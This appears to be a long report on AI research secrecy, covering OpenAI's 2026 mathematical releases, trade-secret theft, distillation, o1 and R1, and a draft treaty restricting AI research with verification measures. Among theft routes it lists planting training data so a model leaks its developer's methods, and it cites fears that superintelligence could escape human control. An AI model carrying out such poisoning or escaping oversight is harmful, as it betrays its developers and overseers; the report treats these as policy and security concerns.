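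Bostrom also saw reasons to favor openness. A narrower lead makes it less likely that one company or state will gain control over everyone else, and openness lets more outsiders contribute to safety. If publication also makes AI arrive sooner, people alive today may benefit from cures that would otherwise have come too late for them. But someone who gives equal weight to all future generations should care more about avoiding a catastrophe than about speed. The twelve-month lead is also useless for safety if the leader uses it only to extend the lead.

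Bostrom was more confident that developers should share safety techniques and be open about their goals, even if they keep code and other methods to themselves. But safety techniques are hard to distinguish from those other methods. Learning from human preferences began as safety research, so a developer following Bostrom's advice would have published it, but it later became part of a product.

### OpenAI's mathematical results

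In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI tried several forms of partial release within a few weeks. It released mathematical proofs but kept the model that produced them private. The company did not claim that the proofs were dangerous, so the episode provides little evidence about misuse. It provides more evidence about how partial release affects scrutiny.

On September 8, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for fluid flow. The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field* (2026) reports that thousands of AI agents worked on it for 88 hours. Hours before the announcement, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had released their own AI-assisted work on related equations. Buckmaster accused OpenAI of copying their approach after word of it spread, and OpenAI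 denied having had access to their work. Three days after the announcement, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest honor in mathematics, warned that AI companies' goals were "severely misaligned" with those of mathematicians, who solve problems mainly to understand something.

Mathematicians had the 166-page proof but learned little from it. According to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), they thought it was correct but very hard to read. OpenAI responded by setting up an independent advisory group of mathematicians, and said the group would not advise it on how fast to proceed.

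Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* describes OpenAI's release of 722 more manuscripts from the model on October 6. OpenAI also published summaries of the model's reasoning, an average figure for compute, and the number of problems attempted, about 4,000. Many of the proofs came with a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Publication quickly exposed mistakes, and a day later the company withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026).

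One of the results, a method for multiplying matrices (large tables of numbers), does bear on building AI, because matrix multiplication takes up most of the computing in a neural network. The method has a theoretical advantage, but Zvi's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) quotes a comment that nobody has found a case where it is faster in practice. If someone finds one, OpenAI will have published an algorithmic insight among hundreds of papers on pure mathematics.

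OpenAI disclosed less than the advisory group had asked for. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that the company did not disclose the prompts or the compute spent on each problem. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, said that people should treat the claim that one agent had solved a problem in a single attempt as unverified until others could use the model and repeat the result. Readers can check a proof without knowing how anyone found it, but claims about the model's ability depend on details that only OpenAI has.

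OpenAI announced three further results on October 26 and released each in a different way. It published the first, a proof about the behavior of waves, directly. It also published a disproof of the exponential time hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how hard certain logic problems are for computers, and asked three computer scientists to examine and explain it. Two of them had helped to propose the hypothesis in 1999. SMARTmania's *Umělá inteligence prý vyvrátila klíčovou hypotézu z roku 1999* reports that the three were not paid and that one said they had signed no secrecy agreement. OpenAI gave the third result, a 1,147-page proof that Yang–Mills theory is mathematically sound, only to a committee of five physicists. Physicists use the theory to describe three of the four fundamental forces. The Tribune's *AI models have produced proofs challenging major theories in maths, computing,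 physics* reports that OpenAI said it did not yet know which of the three approaches was the most useful.

The day before, the advisory group had told AI companies not to choose who sees results first. UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results* lists the group's reasons: access would be unequal, the company would benefit from the reputation of the people it chose, and its choice might be biased. The group recommended using scientific repositories and Lean proofs, and funding the experts who would have to study the results.

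OpenAI and the committee had an argument for waiting. OpenAI said, as quoted in *Secret Unified Physics Slop* (2026), that its models wrote the Yang–Mills proof on September 9 and that it held the proof back until the Lean version was complete on October 16 because the work was so long and complex. The physicists wanted to be convinced the proof was correct before releasing it. An error in the Navier–Stokes release suggests that this caution had some merit. A team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that the release's Lean code did not correspond to the written proof, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), though Hansen believed the code itself did solve the problem. However, Hansen's team found the mismatch because both the code and the written proof were public.

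On November 10 the committee declared itself satisfied and published about a million lines of Lean code. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that the committee still withheld the written proof, which it did not claim to understand fully, and gave no reason. The Columbia mathematician Peter Woit writes in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that within hours other groups were using AI agents to derive similar explanations from the code. Withholding the explanation therefore protected very little once the formal proof was public. By contrast, the Brown students had needed months to rebuild what OpenAI withheld in 2019.

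Woit mainly objected to OpenAI's claim that the work included part of a solution to one of the million-dollar Millennium Prize problems. Once he had the code, he argued that the problem's official description explicitly excludes the kind of proof the model had produced. Other experts were more impressed, including Edward Witten, who helped write that description and called the result a "very important milestone". Outsiders could not have settled such a dispute in October, when they had the announcement but neither the code nor the proof.

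About a month after the announcement, the committee released the remaining material, citing the controversy. *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, also by Woit, records the committee's defense that it was responsible for checking an important and unexpected claim before distributing it. A commenter replied that the claim had spread anyway, because OpenAI had already publicized it. The physicists had withheld only the evidence. This kind of partial release protects readers the least, because an announcement spreads a mistake as well as a full paper would but gives nobody the means to find it.

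The objectors' larger demand was that companies stop testing advanced problems on unreleased systems. The advisory group had opened its first statement with this request because it feared a two-tier science in which the laboratories advance faster than everyone else. The Association for Human Mathematics, a professional organization whose members pledge not to work with commercial AI companies, accused OpenAI of ignoring this central point, according to The Indian Express' *‘Mathematicians did not ask for this’*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that humanity deserves fundamental knowledge and that nobody should withhold a major discovery. Asked by an interviewer whether the company had more unpublished breakthroughs, he answered, "We do. Of course," as TechRadar's *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't slow science paper blitz* reports.

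## How long does an unpublished method stay secret?

Altman was talking about science and mathematics, but AI companies also withhold methods for building AI. Such a method stays secret until somebody steals it, an employee takes it to a new job, or a rival works it out. Nobody has good statistics on how long this takes. In the best-documented case, a major advance stayed private for about a year, and rivals caught up within a few months once its owner was selling a product based on it.

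### The laboratories publish less

Gleave (2025), who runs the safety research nonprofit FAR.AI, recalled in *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025 Opening Remarks* that a few years earlier researchers had posted online almost everything about transformers and pretraining. By the end of 2025, outsiders did not even know how many weights the leading proprietary models had, and companies increasingly relied on architectures and post-training methods that they kept secret.

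In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing current and former staff, reported that Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, had begun waiting six months to publish generative AI papers it considered strategic, and had made it harder for researchers to get permission to publish.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, the scorecard behind the audit of DeepSeek's disclosures, also suggests that companies are disclosing less. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Part of the drop may be due to changes in the criteria and in the companies covered, and the index is better evidence that companies share less in general than that they keep methods secret.

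Companies can keep their methods secret and still disclose information about risk. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, Toner (2026) argued that they could disclose the results of safety tests, the goals they train their models to pursue, and why they think their precautions are sufficient, without helping competitors much. Toner, who heads a technology policy center at Georgetown University and used to sit on OpenAI's board, warned companies against using trade secrecy as an excuse to withhold such information.

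### Why a method is harder to guard than weights

A company can keep a model's weights on a few well-guarded servers. RAND's earlier study of weight security required this from its second security level upward, with no copies on laptops. A company can't confine a method this way, because the people who develop it have to write it down, test it and talk about it. Toner told the senators that an algorithmic secret may be a single sentence in a messaging app.

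In a study RAND published in July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe four properties that affect how easily a method leaks. A trick that fits in a sentence leaks more easily than a training system of tens of thousands of lines of code. A method that many engineers must know to do their jobs is more exposed than one known to a small team. Where a method is kept also matters, because breaking into a code library takes different skills from getting a researcher to talk. Finally, some methods are visible in the product. Any customer can see that a model reasons at length before answering, though a subtle training trick may leave no trace in the model's answers. The researchers found no strong link between a method's value and how easy it is to defend.

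They list 44 ways to steal a method. Most also apply to weights and appeared in the earlier study, such as breaking into software, bribing staff, or compromising a supplier. Six are new:

- drawing an employee into revealing conversation
- learning from a former employee
- reading a screen over someone's shoulder
- watching or listening from outside the building
- doing so from inside it
- planting training data that later makes a model give away what it has learned about its developer's methods

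Twenty specialists in AI and security helped compile and rate the list, ten of them at a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025. They worried most about people, and they also thought that even an amateur could exploit exposed passwords, badly configured systems or a talkative former employee. Nobody has checked these opinions against a count of actual leaks, which would be hard to make because a company may never notice that a rival has learned a one-sentence idea.

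Most of the known thefts involved more than a single method. Toner cites an intruder who got into OpenAI's internal messages in 2023 and took information about its methods. She also describes Linwei Ding, who copied confidential files while working at Google, many of them about its AI chips. In January 2026 he became the first person convicted on AI-related charges under the Economic Espionage Act. In April hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to the leading laboratories. Zvi reports in *AI #192* that friendly hackers testing Anthropic's security used weaknesses in other companies' software to reach its Slack, the messaging service where much of the company's work takes place.

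### What better security would cost

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose five levels of security, each meant to stop a stronger attacker than the last. Every level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Attacker's resources | Some of the added measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 | Detection of intruders on the network |
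| 2 | Professional opportunists | One skilled person, several weeks, $10,000 | Encrypted devices, sharing research only with teams that need it |
| 3 | Criminal groups and disloyal employees | Ten professionals, several months, $1 million, or an insider's access | Formal separation of projects, monitoring of staff behavior, no personal devices |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state hackers | 100 specialists, a year, $10 million | Networks cut off from the internet, travel rules, false information planted to expose leaks |
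| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, $1 billion | Isolated buildings, security clearances, no remote work, living quarters on site |

Even the fifth level comes with a hedge, since its definition is a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most such operations.

From the second level up, the main defense is to give each person only part of the secret. At the fifth level, nobody may work on more than one of the most sensitive projects. The RAND team considers this rule particularly hard on AI research, because researchers often make progress by combining ideas from different projects. A laboratory that enforced it might protect its lead from theft but lose part of that lead by working more slowly. The specialists largely agreed about the costs and the threat, but disagreed about whether the protection was worth the disruption.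 Most of those from the intelligence services thought shielded and soundproofed rooms were essential against states, while some from commercial cybersecurity doubted that the rooms were worth the money.

The buildings and clearances for the fifth level can take years to arrange, but some innovations are valuable for only weeks before others match or surpass them. The highest levels therefore make sense only for a company that expects a long series of valuable secrets. Even then, security can't prevent a rival from having the same idea independently.

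### What trade-secret law protects

In the United States, a trade secret needs no registration and can last indefinitely. According to Mondaq's *AI May Be The Missing Link To Your Company’s Trade Secret Theft*, information qualifies if it is valuable because others don't know it and can't readily find it out by proper means, and if its owner makes reasonable efforts to keep it secret. A training method can meet both conditions. The owner can sue anyone who gets it through theft, bribery, misrepresentation, espionage or a breach of confidence, and anyone who uses it knowing that someone else got it that way. A court can forbid further use and award damages.

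A company that keeps a method secret has no legal claim against a rival who develops it independently or learns it by lawfully taking a product apart, as Mondaq's *Patents Or Trade Secrets?* explains. A patent would protect against both. However, the patent office typically publishes an application within 18 months, which ends the secret, and Mondaq's *Can You Keep (An AI) Secret?* notes that examiners and courts have rejected various AI inventions as abstract ideas.

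Protection ends when the information becomes public, even if a thief or a careless employee is to blame. The owner can still sue the thief, so Wright (2025) goes slightly too far in *From Patents to Privacy* by writing that the owner then has no recourse. But no court can make the method secret again or stop strangers from using what is now general knowledge.

Methods are hardest to keep secret when employees leave. California, where many of the leading laboratories are, does not enforce most agreements that would keep people from joining a competitor. An engineer who changes jobs may use general skill and experience but not trade secrets, and it is unclear which of the two includes the engineer's memory of which approaches failed. Mondaq's *AI And Trade Secret Protection* argues that such knowledge can be worth more than any file and that the law barely protects it. To sue over it, a company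 has to describe the failed approaches in detail, which reveals them to the competitor. Judges can seal court papers, so this is less of a problem than the article suggests, but a company that never wrote the failures down will struggle to prove what it lost.

Apple has sued OpenAI over trade secrets. Mint's *Intellectual property isn't what it once was* treats the suit as a test of how much knowledge an employee may take to a rival, and points out that the disputed advantage may be gone by the time such a case reaches trial.

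### Copying what a model can do

A rival can also ignore the method and copy the results. In distillation, a developer uses the output of a strong model, the teacher, to train a weaker one, the student. Researchers at Google developed the technique in 2015 for image and speech recognition. In that version, the student learns from the teacher's full set of probabilities as well as its top answer. If the teacher gives each possible answer x the probability p(x) and the student gives it q(x), training reduces

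−Σ p(x) log q(x),

which is smallest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. Customers of a commercial language model usually see only the finished text. A company that wants to distill it therefore sends it many questions and trains its own model on the replies, as if a person had written them.

Toner stressed that distillation is often legitimate. Google makes its cheaper Gemini Flash models by distilling its larger ones, and academics distill commercial models for research. The companies object when competitors do it. Anthropic reported in 2026 that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had used over 24,000 accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its models. According to Beck Reed Riden's *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context*, the exchanges targeted Claude's skill in reasoning, programming and acting as an agent. DeepSeek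 used about 800,000 examples to train small models to imitate its own reasoning model, so 16 million exchanges would be enough to improve a model substantially.

How much difference they made is unknown. Toner doubts that distillation is the main reason Chinese companies stay close behind American ones. Distillation can't copy a whole model, but mostly supplies training data that lets a developer shorten or skip some stages of the work. She also credits Chinese researchers with real innovation.

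Distillation transfers an ability without revealing the method behind it. A student model can learn to solve equations from its teacher's solutions, while the student's developers learn little about how the teacher was trained to solve them. A laboratory may therefore keep its method secret and still lose most of the commercial advantage.

Whether the law forbids this is not settled. All three American companies that reported such activity called it a breach of their terms of service, which is a matter of contract. Toner thinks that recreating a competitor's training data in this way could count as acquiring a trade secret by improper means. False names on the accounts would strengthen that argument, because misrepresentation is an improper means, but a company that openly paid for access could compare itself to someone who buys a machine and takes it apart. Technical defenses also have drawbacks,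 since stricter monitoring flags honest customers too, and they may then go elsewhere.

### OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1

Reasoning models are the clearest case of a secret method being rediscovered. Since 2022, researchers had been asking language models to write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before answering. OpenAI went further with o1, using reinforcement learning to make those steps more productive. On a qualifying exam for the American mathematics olympiad, o1 solved 74 percent of the problems, compared with 12 percent for the company's earlier GPT-4o.

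| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 2023 | The press reports on a secret OpenAI project called Q*, which led to o1 |
| February 2024 | DeepSeek publishes a reinforcement learning method for mathematics |
| September 12, 2024 | OpenAI releases o1-preview and withholds the method |
| November 20, 2024 | DeepSeek offers a preview of its own reasoning model |
| December 2024 | Google releases a reasoning model, and DeepSeek reports that it trained V3 partly on output from an early R1 |
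| January 20, 2025 | DeepSeek publishes R1's weights and a paper on the method |

OpenAI's announcement of o1 revealed that the method was reinforcement learning applied to the chain of thought, and that results improved with more training and more time to think, but it gave no algorithm or data. The company also hid the model's actual chain of thought and showed customers a summary, which made o1 harder to distill. It acknowledged that it did this partly for competitive reasons.

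DeepSeek's published method is simple. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, say sixteen. A program checks each one and gives it a reward r, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. (There was also a small reward for using the right format.) Each answer then gets a score

A = (r − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards,

and training makes answers with a positive score more likely and the others less likely. If four of the sixteen are correct, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer scores about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. A correct answer to a hard question therefore counts for more than one to an easy question.

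DeepSeek applied this directly to V3's base model, without showing it examples of good reasoning. On the same olympiad exam, the model's score rose from 15.6 to 71 percent, and it learned by itself to write longer solutions and to check them. For R1 itself, the company started with a few thousand readable examples and added further rounds of training. The paper also describes two failed approaches that were more elaborate, the kind of knowledge that companies usually keep secret.

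The dates support independent development. The scoring rule above comes from DeepSeek's paper of February 2024, seven months before o1 appeared. OpenAI hid o1's chain of thought, so DeepSeek had little to copy, and the experiment on the base model did not need copied reasoning. Moonshot AI published a similar method in the same week as R1, so at least two companies had developed one.

DeepSeek could have developed its algorithm independently and still had help from OpenAI's models. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen signs of distillation by DeepSeek, and in February 2026 it told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions to harvest answers, according to Beck Reed Riden. DeepSeek has said that it did not deliberately train on OpenAI's output, but that the web pages used to pretrain V3 included text written by OpenAI's models. Such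 text could have given the base model a head start in reasoning. If OpenAI's accusation is true, it would explain part of R1's quality but not where DeepSeek got the algorithm, because a chatbot's answers don't contain the algorithm used to train it.

The release of o1 in September 2024 probably helped rivals most, because it showed that large-scale reinforcement learning on chains of thought was worth the expense, which they had previously had to guess. OpenAI had kept the method private for at least ten months before the release. DeepSeek had a preview ready ten weeks after the release and published a full recipe a little over four months after it. Buck and Anders write in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI* that OpenAI had wrongly assumed the other companies already knew about the method, though they know this only from hearsay. If so, the secret lasted partly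 because nobody else realized there was anything to look for.

### How many months does secrecy buy?

Two estimates from May 2026 give a rough idea of how far ahead the leading AI companies are. Epoch AI put the best open-weight models about four months behind the best closed ones. Buck and Anders, writing for the safety organization Redwood Research, asked what an outsider would gain by working inside a leading AI company. Buck's median guess was that it would be like learning everything 2.5 months earlier than he otherwise would. Company employees he asked gave similar answers.

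The open-weight lag depends on more than secrecy, and the other factors can lengthen or shorten it. Developers of open models generally have fewer chips and worse data, so they would trail even if every method were public. Buck and Anders note that these developers also probably distill a good deal from the leaders, which narrows the gap in ability but not the gap in methods. The lag is counted only from the leading model's release, so it leaves out any time the leader spent using the method in private. For o1, that private period was longer than the lag.

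The figure of 2.5 months measures something different again, because Buck was thinking of information that would help him make AI safer. Much of it was about how companies train their models' character and how they respond to problems, and he considered algorithms the least important part. He is also an unusually well-connected outsider who hears plenty of rumors, whereas an employee learns only some of one company's secrets. The same access might be worth far more to an engineer in another country who is trying to build a competing model.

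Both estimates nevertheless fit what Gleave observed at the end of 2025. Secrecy had increased and training runs cost hundreds of millions of dollars, yet the number of developers at or near the frontier was growing.

### Are secrets worth more than chips?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expected secrecy to matter much more. In his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024), he argued that the easy spread of past methods was a poor guide to the future because the laboratories had stopped publishing them. The laboratories were also running short of new text to train on, so he expected further progress to depend on new techniques that only they would have. He predicted that these secrets would come to matter more than far larger clusters of chips, but he thought the laboratories guarded them so badly that China would soon have them.

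A lead in months can be expressed as a saving in compute. If algorithmic efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, a developer whose methods are m months ahead needs g^(m/12) times less compute than its rivals to get the same result.

| Lead in methods | g = 3 | g = 6 | g = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 months | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| 4 months | 1.4 | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| 14 months | 3.6 | 8.1 | 15 |

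The last row is the time from the first reports of Q* to the publication of R1. At the leads people estimate today, secret methods help less than doubling the cluster would, or slightly more on the fastest estimate of progress. To help as much as having ten times as many chips, they would have to stay secret for about two years if g is 3, or one year if g is 10.

The calculation is unfair to Aschenbrenner because it spreads progress evenly over time, while his argument was about breakthroughs. The method behind o1 was one, and a company without it could hardly have matched o1's skill in mathematics by training a somewhat larger model of the old kind. He was right that laboratories would find such methods and hide them, but so far they have not been able to hide them for long after selling the resulting models. In the MIT study of 809 models, which used data from before the spread of reasoning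 models, compute also explained much more of the difference in performance than company-specific advantages did.

A company could keep a method secret longer by not selling anything made with it. Buck and Anders think competition currently prevents this, since OpenAI could no longer hold back a leading model for seven months, as it did with GPT-4. They expect that to change if one company gets far enough ahead, for instance because its own models are speeding up its research. That company could then use its best systems internally and release weaker ones, so outsiders would not get the kind of clue that o1 gave DeepSeek.

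### Will AI rediscover what others hide?

Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's former chief futurist, draws the opposite conclusion from the automation of research. He joined OpenAI in 2017 and worked there on safety research, according to the speaker notes for his *OpenAI's Chief Futurist on AGI and What's Next* (2026). In a talk published on November 13, 2026, he argued that confidentiality will be a less effective defense than it used to be, as reported in ITmedia's *AI時代は「技術を隠す」戦略が通用しない？* (roughly, "Does hiding technology no longer work in the age of AI?"). According to the article, companies and states have kept their advantage by preventing leaks, but a rival with a capable AI system won't need a leak, because the system can arrive at the same technology by itself.

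ITmedia adds that AI has already reached unpublished scientific findings independently. The best-known example is from microbiology. In early 2025 José Penadés of Imperial College London asked Google's "AI co-scientist", a system of cooperating language models, how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria. His group had spent years finding the answer and had not yet published it. The system proposed it within two days. Penadés was so surprised that he asked Google whether it had access to his computer. But his group had published an important part of the answer in 2023, and Penadés later explained that all the pieces were already in print separately and the system had put them together.

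That makes the example weaker evidence of discovery from nothing, but a stronger warning to anyone with a secret, because companies regularly reveal fragments of theirs through products, job advertisements, rumors and the work of former employees. Lawyers already worry about this. The Mondaq article on trade-secret theft describes concerns that AI helped a competitor reconstruct stolen information from incomplete parts. Another Mondaq article, on institutional knowledge, describes a hypothetical engineer who leaves with no documents, tells a language model what he remembers, and gets back a working approximation.

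For methods of building AI, the evidence is indirect. Agents can now tune a small model well, and Clark quotes Intology as saying that the makers of PostTrainBench had verified its result and checked it strictly for cheating. But those agents could draw on all the public literature on post-training, and agents given open research questions did badly. Documenting the rediscovery of a secret training method would also require the method's owner to confirm the match, and no company has a reason to tell a rival that its guess is right. Even when two groups publish the same thing, outsiders may be unable to tell rediscovery from a leak, as the quarrel over the Navier–Stokes proof showed.

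An AI that has the right idea still has to test it. Some methods show a benefit only in very large training runs, so a rival with few chips might generate a hundred plausible ideas, including the correct one, and be unable to identify it.

But if Achiam is right and AI makes research four times faster for everyone, a method that now takes rivals ten months to rediscover would take them two and a half. The leader would also work four times faster, making as much progress in those two and a half months as it now makes in ten, so its lead would stay the same. If only the leader had the faster AI, its rivals would still need ten months, and in that time the leader could do work that would now take it forty. Achiam's argument therefore depends on rivals having AI about as good as the leader's. Open-weight models that trail by a few months would nearly give them that, but rivals would lack it if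 the leader kept its best systems to itself and they had no close substitute.

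## Could research on new AI methods be restricted before it is published?

A company that keeps a method secret only delays its discovery by rivals, who can find it themselves. Governments would have to restrict the research everywhere to prevent that discovery. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), by four researchers at MIRI, is the fullest plan for doing this. It drafts a treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition against building superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task. The researchers fear that such a system would escape human control and cause human extinction, and they would keep the restrictions for decades if necessary. They concede that no government is ready to sign the treaty.

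### What the draft would forbid

Article VIII of the draft covers four kinds of research:

- better ways of training general-purpose AI, if they would significantly advance it toward superintelligence or dramatically reduce the compute it needs
- training methods that would let someone work outside monitored data centers or evade the limits on compute
- advances in manufacturing AI chips
- more powerful or more efficient chip designs

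The article applies to every approach to AI, including ones that don't use neural networks. Research for a particular purpose, such as drug discovery or climate modeling, stays legal as long as it does not advance general abilities.

An international technical body would class each restricted activity as controlled or prohibited. Researchers could continue controlled work under supervision. Member states would have to prevent prohibited work, and nobody could fund, host, supervise, teach or publish it. A Research Controls division, with a representative from every member state, would interpret these categories and propose changes, which the United States and China could each veto. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could change the categories immediately, which could make a line of research illegal, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless both countries approved it.

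Each state would set its own penalties, which would have to be severe enough to deter people. A scientist who discovered a restricted result by accident would report it through a secure channel. In a footnote, Scher and colleagues suggest that states might treat the deliberate pursuit of superintelligence as a crime against humanity.

The draft would restrict the use of methods that are already public. It would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and could use only techniques on an official list. Smaller runs would need no permission. Together with Article VIII, these rules would apply before research begins, before publication, while knowledge spreads, and when someone uses it.

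The wording of Article VIII leaves its most important boundary open, which is how large an improvement must be for the ban to apply. Gundlach and colleagues found that most improvements to the transformer since 2017 had each cut the compute needed by less than a factor of two. If "dramatically" excludes improvements of that size, permitted papers could still add up to a large saving, but if it includes them, the ban covers most research on training language models. In their commentary, Scher and colleagues take the broad reading and say the ban would need to cover all research that might make AI cheaper to train or more capable. They hope it would do negligible damage outside AI but accept that it must be "somewhat broad" within the field.

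The exemption for particular applications is also easy to misapply. The transformer would probably have qualified as a translation method, and reclassifying it later would not have undone the paper's publication.

### Why the draft goes beyond chips

The treaty would put every cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips into a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s running at full speed would need about a week to perform 10²² operations and about two years to perform 10²⁴. If better methods cut the computation needed to a third each year, then after three years the same unmonitored chips could train a model in about four weeks that would take 10²⁴ operations with today's methods. To keep up, inspectors would have to monitor smaller and smaller clusters, and eventually home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that this is feasible and also consider it morally undesirable.

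Sudden advances worry them more than steady progress because governments would get little warning. They cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of progress at the usual rate. Someone might also develop an approach to AI that needs far fewer chips than neural networks, in which case the chip limits would achieve little.

### How much computing it takes to find a new method

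Limits on chips might slow these advances too if researchers needed large clusters to make them. Peter Barnett, another of the treaty's four drafters, had examined whether they did a few months earlier in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025). He listed 36 improvements to pretraining that Meta and DeepSeek used in Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and their predecessors. For each one, he estimated the total compute used to train the models in the paper that introduced it, including those trained only for comparison. He also estimated how many operations per second the researchers' chips could perform.

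The experiments behind the transformer took about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations. They ran on one machine with eight P100s, an older Nvidia chip, which together were less than a tenth as fast as a single H100. Eight H100s could do that many operations in an afternoon. Nine of the 36 improvements took hardly any operations, because they perform the same calculation faster, and checking that the answer is unchanged doesn't require training a whole model. Some of these still need a lot of hardware for a short time. For example, the work on ZeRO, a technique for dividing training among many chips, used about as much computing power as 50 H100s provide.

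About half of the 36 improvements needed less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. The treaty would leave clusters of 16 H100s unmonitored, so its chip limits alone would have left at least half of this research possible. A cap on total operations, set at the amount used to train GPT-2, would have blocked only about half of the improvements. Barnett concludes that caps on computing power are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that American export controls on chips are unlikely to slow it much in rival countries.

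The research took more compute than his figures show, perhaps much more. Papers rarely report the compute spent on ideas that failed, and he did not count later experiments that showed an improvement still worked in a large model. He also left out post-training and could not include methods that companies keep secret. But researchers with few chips would plan their experiments more carefully and abandon bad ideas sooner, so his figures don't show the minimum they would need.

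Caps on compute might block more research in the future than they would have in the past, because improvements have been taking more compute to find. Barnett's data show that the number of operations grew about 2.5-fold a year among improvements that needed a significant number of them. If the trends in his data continued, the median improvement in 2028 would take 10²⁴ operations and hardware equal to about 1,000 H100 chips. Barnett expects, however, that strict caps would push researchers toward improvements that take little compute to find and help most with small models, and these improvements are the hardest for inspectors to notice.

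### Could anyone check?

A state that gives up research will want evidence that its rivals have done the same. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 measures that could provide some. Aaron Scher is another of the treaty's drafters, so his assessment is not independent, though he is frank about what might not work. He leaves open which research to ban. He considers three kinds of violator: a secret state project, a well-known company that generally obeys the law, and academics with strong convictions and few resources.

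| What the measures apply to | Number of measures | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Secret projects | 8 | Rewards for whistleblowers, interviews with researchers |
| Organizations known to be capable of restricted research | 12 | Automated review of their code, official review of papers before publication |
| Chips already under monitoring | 5 | Checking whether a training run uses a new method |
| The spread of the means to do the research | 3 | Better protection for existing algorithms, limits on AI models that could do AI research |

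Whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work would probably be the best ways to find a secret project. Scher cites the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives people who report financial crimes 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A treaty could also offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. Scher also lists lie detectors, but notes that scientists have not established their reliability.

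Software could scan all the code and research documents at known companies and report to inspectors only whether it had found a violation, without revealing the companies' other secrets. The inspectors would still have to make sure that the software had access to everything and that nobody had manipulated its results.

Checking training runs addresses part of the problem that Barnett found. A group with a few hidden chips might discover a better method, but it would need a large cluster to build a leading model with that method. If the cluster were monitored, inspectors could examine the code and see a method that had not existed before the treaty. They would then know that somebody had done forbidden research, even if they never found the hidden chips.

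Scher has several reasons for hope. He estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people can advance the leading models, few enough for a government to keep track of many of them. Practitioners say many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and Gundlach and colleagues found that some of the most valuable improvements give their full benefit only at scale. Confirming such ideas takes more chips, which makes the researchers easier to notice. Most people also obey the law, and investors avoid illegal projects. Scher guesses that a ban would cut the effort going into this research to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level.

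If new methods reduce the compute needed for a given AI capability threefold each year, and progress slows in proportion to research effort, cutting that effort tenfold would lengthen the time needed for a hundredfold reduction in compute from about four years to about forty. But progress would probably fall by less than effort, because the people who continued might be the most capable and determined, and a state could still give a secret project everything it needed.

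Scher worries most about data centers that inspectors don't know about. Half of the improvements Barnett studied needed so little hardware that Scher knows of no reliable way to find every cluster that size. The danger grows as AI systems take over the research. A government can watch a few thousand people, but anyone who has the weights of a capable model can copy it and run it on hidden chips, without needing human experts who might reveal the work. Scher suggests preventing such models from being built, for example by limiting computer code to 5 percent of a model's training data, but he says nobody can currently establish an upper limit on what a model can do.

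This part of the plan is already harder to carry out. In 2025, the treaty's drafters thought existing models could not obviously do much to advance AI research, so inspectors could concentrate on new training runs. By November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist had reported that AI made meaningful contributions to the design of the company's latest models. Inspectors would now also have to watch what people ask existing models to do.

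If companies registered their research plans in advance, officials could stop a project before it produced anything. But officials would have to predict where the research would lead, which Scher calls inherently difficult. Registration would mainly prevent accidental violations and make it harder for violators to claim ignorance.

International inspections have a political weakness as well. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member's territory, and the other member may not refuse, but no member has ever used this right. The draft AI treaty gives inspectors less power, because its governing council, which at first would consist only of the United States and China, would have to approve each special inspection unanimously. Either country could therefore block an inspection of its own sites. To compensate, the draft has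 both countries run their own intelligence efforts, which they would surely do even without the treaty.

### Objections and replies

The most obvious danger is repression. Officials with the power to question researchers, follow their careers and read their code could also use that power against political opponents. Scher himself warns of this, and of excessive surveillance and the suppression of legitimate research. He thinks whistleblower programs carry little of this risk, while other measures would need extremely careful design.

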